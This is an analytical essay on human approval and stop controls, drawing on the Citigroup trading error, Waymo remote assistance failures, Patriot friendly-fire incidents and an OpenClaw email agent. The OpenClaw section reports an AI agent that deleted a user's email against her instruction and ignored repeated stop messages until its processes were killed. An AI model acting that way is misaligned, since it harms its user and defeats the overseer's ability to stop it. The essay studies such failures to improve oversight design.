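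The trader found the error at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. Cancelling the order then took "several attempts". The bank sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, so if sales were steady, it may have sold roughly $350 million in the three and a half minutes between noticing a problem and stopping the sale.

Both regulators identify the same missing control, a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory have been worth $698 billion without breaking it. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave London the $4 billion basket limit. It also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

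The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a basket limit would have prevented the incident. This is safer than most claims about what might have happened, because the rule involves no human judgement and the order was more than 100 times over the limit. The limit would still need to reject any basket whose value it cannot calculate, since the missing price had already removed the basket's value from the corresponding soft warning.

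A $4 billion limit would not stop a sale of $2.9 billion, which is 50 times what the trader intended. Catching an error of that size depends on the soft stop, which had lost most of its meaning. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed the same type of warning box and reported that traders received it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors found that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. A better box would have shown the basket's value beside the desk's usual trade size on one line at the top, and asked the trader to re-enter the intended value before continuing.

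Displaying the value more clearly would probably not have been enough. The second box showed $196 billion, with only a count of orders beside it, and the trader still clicked "OK". The first box also treated the basket as separate orders, cancelling 58 and releasing the others. When dozens of orders in one basket each exceed $2 billion, the most likely explanation is that the whole basket is wrong, so the software should have held all of it.

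Staff had also weakened one of the automatic controls, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, they raised that threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. During the incident the control suspended only eight orders. Approval systems for agents can weaken in the same way if someone loosens a rule during a busy week, so a temporary exception should expire unless a person renews it.

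### Waymo: the same question from many cars

Waymo's driverless taxis send a request for help to a remote worker when their software has low confidence about something on the road. The worker gives information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and directed its cars to pull over.

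The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At a city hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on its phone line for emergency crews.

Under approval by consent, waiting is usually a safe default, but in San Francisco it caused harm. The simple queue model used earlier assumes that requests arrive independently, but one power cut gave many cars the same problem at once. Extra staff would have helped only if they were already on duty, and on an ordinary day they would have had little to do.

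Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and is now giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but the 7,000 crossings don't show that the cars can cross safely without the checks. Waymo does not separate crossings that a person confirmed from those the cars made alone, and it gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times.

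Other changes could have kept a person involved. A worker could have confirmed once that the lights were out across a district, and the software could have applied that answer to every car there. Cars that had waited longer than a set time could have pulled over before blocking a junction, without a fleet-wide order. Emergency crews could have had a line that did not depend on the same overloaded staff.

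The order in which workers answer requests also matters. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking each other, so workers may need to move particular cars first. With a queue that treats each car separately, they could release one that is still blocked. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued that the power cut showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

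### Waymo: a wrong "No" in Austin

Three weeks later, a remote worker did answer a car's query, but incorrectly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions on that road to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the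 car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car had acted correctly before it requested human input, and in this case the human check turned a correct action into an illegal and dangerous one. A rule that counts only the harmful actions a reviewer prevents would leave out this error.

The NTSB account does not include what the worker could see, how long the worker took to answer or why the answer was wrong. Each possible cause has a different fix. If the worker pressed the wrong button, a one-second hold with an undo option might have been enough. If the image was small or blurred, the screen should have had a close view of the stop arms and a "Can't tell" button that kept the car stopped. If the worker saw other cars driving past and assumed the road was clear, a larger picture of the whole street could have made the error more likely.

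Whatever the cause, the wording is a problem because it combines two questions. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The screen could instead offer "School bus, signals on", "School bus, signals off", "Not a school bus" and "Can't tell". A worker who recognised the bus would then have to judge its signals separately.

Software could also have kept the car stopped while it detected an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answered. This would usually delay the car only briefly, since a school bus seldom stays at one stop for long. But it would protect children only if the car recognised the stop arm reliably, and there are reasons to doubt that. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school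 year by the time the company recalled its vehicles in December 2025. The recall was for a software update to 3,067 cars. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes a further pass in Austin on 25 March 2026.

Waymo can carry out its plan to have cars send fewer requests during power cuts and still answer more carefully in cases like the one in Austin. A car stuck at a junction whose traffic lights are out can hold up an ambulance, while a car waiting behind a school bus's stop arm loses perhaps a minute. The fallback for an unanswered or doubtful request should therefore depend on the question and on where the car has stopped.

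### Patriot: a wrong label and pressure to fire

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* concludes that this happened because Patriot had wrongly classified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The operators therefore had reason to think they were the target, and they fired under their rules for self-defence.

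The classification depended partly on how an object moved. *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a discussion among pilots, contains a copy of the British Board of Inquiry's findings. The Board said the army's criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them when it began descending towards the airfield. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

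A second check failed at the same time. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the two-man crew to be working normally. The battery therefore received no sign that the aircraft was friendly.

The operators had little time to decide whether to fire at something their own system had labelled an incoming weapon. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early, which makes sense against a real missile because hesitation could kill them.

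Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements during the main combat phase. This agrees with Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which reports that Patriot apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. In a third incident, Patriot wrongly tracked a US fighter as a threat, and the fighter bombed the radar.

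The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, covers these incidents in the public summary of its review. SpaceNews reported that the Board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The Board also criticised the systems used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors.

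Giving the operators a greater role would have helped little in the Tornado case without better information. They already had a decision to make, but the label, the missing IFF reply, their rules and their training all gave them reasons to fire. The battery was also operating in "autonomous mode", according to FlightGlobal, for reasons connected with its communications equipment. The term probably means working without links to other units, rather than launching missiles without a human decision. If so, the operators had no easy way to ask anyone else about the aircraft.

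The most useful change to the screen would have been to separate what the radar measured from what the software concluded. It could have shown the object's speed, height and path beside the label, with a note that it was descending towards a friendly airfield. A missing IFF reply should have appeared as "No reply", since neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would reply. However, the extra figures could have slowed a crew under pressure when responding to a real attack. Narrower criteria are the safer improvement because they would have helped before the operators had to read anything.

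The screen was one of several problems. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors from the Board of Inquiry, including aircraft routing, airspace control, and orders and instructions. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### OpenClaw: asking an agent to stop

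OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told it to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to do anything until she said so. The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was much larger. According to her explanation, which Willison reproduced, this inbox triggered compaction, or shortening of the earlier conversation, and the agent lost her original instruction. The agent then began deleting messages. A screenshot shows commands to search the inbox, followed by what the agent called a "nuclear option", which would move everything older than 15 February to the trash except items on a keep list.

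At 6:00 pm, Yue used her phone to ask the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. The agent carried on, and she wrote that she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

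Yue said what she wanted within about a minute of her first question, but her phone only let her message the agent, not control the program running it. A requested stop is a message, so it works only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly and follows it. An enforced stop acts on the software around the model, so it works whatever the model outputs next.

Her messages could have failed in at least two ways. The program may have held them until the agent finished its current work, so the model didn't see them in time, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshot does not show which happened. An enforced stop would have worked in either case. Ending the processes on her computer was an improvised version of an enforced stop, and it did stop the agent.

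A proper stop button needs to do several things in order:

1. The program refuses every new tool call from the agent.
2. It ends any command that is already running. One note in the screenshot says to keep looping until everything old is gone, and a command written as a loop can continue after the model has stopped.
3. It withdraws the agent's access to the email account, in case part of the work is running on another computer.
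4. It asks the email service which messages have moved, and shows the user that list with an option to restore them.

The button also has to be available wherever the user receives the agent's messages. Yue could watch the deletions on her phone but could stop them only at her desk. A developer can test the button with a dummy agent that ignores all messages and keeps issuing commands. If those commands still run after someone presses the button, it works only when the agent complies.

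A user can ask a model to wait for approval, or software can enforce the wait. Yue's instruction to wait was part of the conversation, so compaction removed it. A standing rule that software checks before every tool call, as in the system Yan built, would have survived because the model doesn't have to remember it. An even simpler solution for this task, if the email service and OpenClaw allowed it, was to give the agent read-only access until Yue had approved the list of deletions, since it only needed to read email to suggest them.

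Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, similarly concludes that the system did not treat Yue's restriction as durable. Huang also argues that approving individual operations is the wrong level of control because harm can build up over several steps. But Yue had forbidden every deletion, so a check on individual operations would have caught the first one.

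After the incident, the agent wrote that it had broken her instruction and would not do so again. Such a promise offers no protection, because it is only more text in a conversation that the program may later shorten.

The Financial Conduct Authority notice includes a requirement that firms using trading algorithms have "kill functionality" that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately. The Citigroup trader nevertheless needed several attempts to cancel one basket, so companies have to test such a control under realistic conditions. Stopping can also cause harm if it leaves the work in a bad state. A car that stops in a junction blocks traffic, which is why Waymo had its cars pull over. An agent that is moving files may need to finish or reverse the current move before stopping.

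### Time, information, defaults and reversibility

The two Waymo incidents need separate rows because they went wrong in opposite ways.

| Incident | Time to answer | Information | If the person did nothing | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | No stated limit before the sale; 14 minutes until the trader stopped it | Correct total shown, but after a misleading field and hundreds of warnings | Before "OK", the order waited; afterwards, it ran | The trader could cancel unsold shares only |
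| San Francisco | Unpublished; the backlog caused delays | What workers saw is unpublished | The car waited and could block the road | Nobody could undo the delay to the ambulance |
| Austin | Unpublished | A question in two parts; what the worker saw is unpublished | The car probably stayed where it was | None once the car had passed, though nobody was hurt |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Short, with training that favoured early fire | A wrong label and no IFF reply | The battery probably held fire, at the risk of a missile hitting it | None |
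| OpenClaw | At least three minutes of failed messages | Running commentary from the agent | Deletion continued | Possible for messages still in the trash |

More time would have helped the Patriot operators only if it had brought new evidence, such as a change in the aircraft's path. It might not have helped the Citigroup trader, who spent less than a minute on a decision with no stated deadline. Yue had already made the right decision, and every minute without a working control meant more deleted email.

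The default can also change partway through a task. Citigroup's order needed consent until the trader clicked "OK", and after that it ran unless somebody vetoed it. The staff who might have vetoed it had not seen the original order and were looking elsewhere for the cause of the falling market. A company that lets an agent start a long task after one approval changes the default in the same way, so it should decide in advance who will watch the task, which alerts they will receive and how they can stop it.

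Being able to reverse an action mattered most when the action was spread over time. Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $196 billion the trader had released, largely because the algorithm worked slowly and other controls suspended most of the orders. An agent that deletes email in batches of 20, with a pause after each, would give its user a chance to notice a mistake. The Patriot operators had no such protection, because a missile launch cannot be split into small, reversible parts.

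### The approvals that nobody counted

An incident report starts from a failure, so it rarely includes how often the same screen worked. Austin's remote workers may have given a hundred correct answers about school buses for every wrong one, or a hundred thousand. The 18% figure for Patriot is the share of friendly aircraft among everything the batteries fired at, so it also leaves out the times when operators saw a wrong label and held their fire.

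Sometimes the company itself lacks a record of overrides. Citigroup was not monitoring them, so it could not reliably tell how often traders were right to dismiss the warning box, or how many smaller errors had passed through it. Records of the overrides that caused no trouble would have helped show whether the warnings were useful.

Evidence about the proposed changes is just as uneven. A hard limit on basket value would almost certainly have stopped the Citigroup order, but the regulators do not report how many intended trades the New York limit had blocked since 2013. An enforced stop on Yue's phone would probably have saved some of her email, since ending the processes by hand did work. Nobody can establish the effect of a clearer question in Austin or a better display in a Patriot battery, because it depends on how a particular person would have responded. People who know the outcome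 also find the decisive clue much more easily than the person who had to find it at the time.

A quiet period after a redesign proves little when errors are rare. If each answer has a chance r of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose remote workers wrongly release a car once in every 10,000 school-bus questions. If a new screen made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of no errors in the next 10,000 answers. That chance would fall to 5% over about 30,000 answers. A company could learn faster by replaying recorded cases, including the one from Austin, to workers who don't know which version of the screen is being tested, and counting both kinds of wrong answers.
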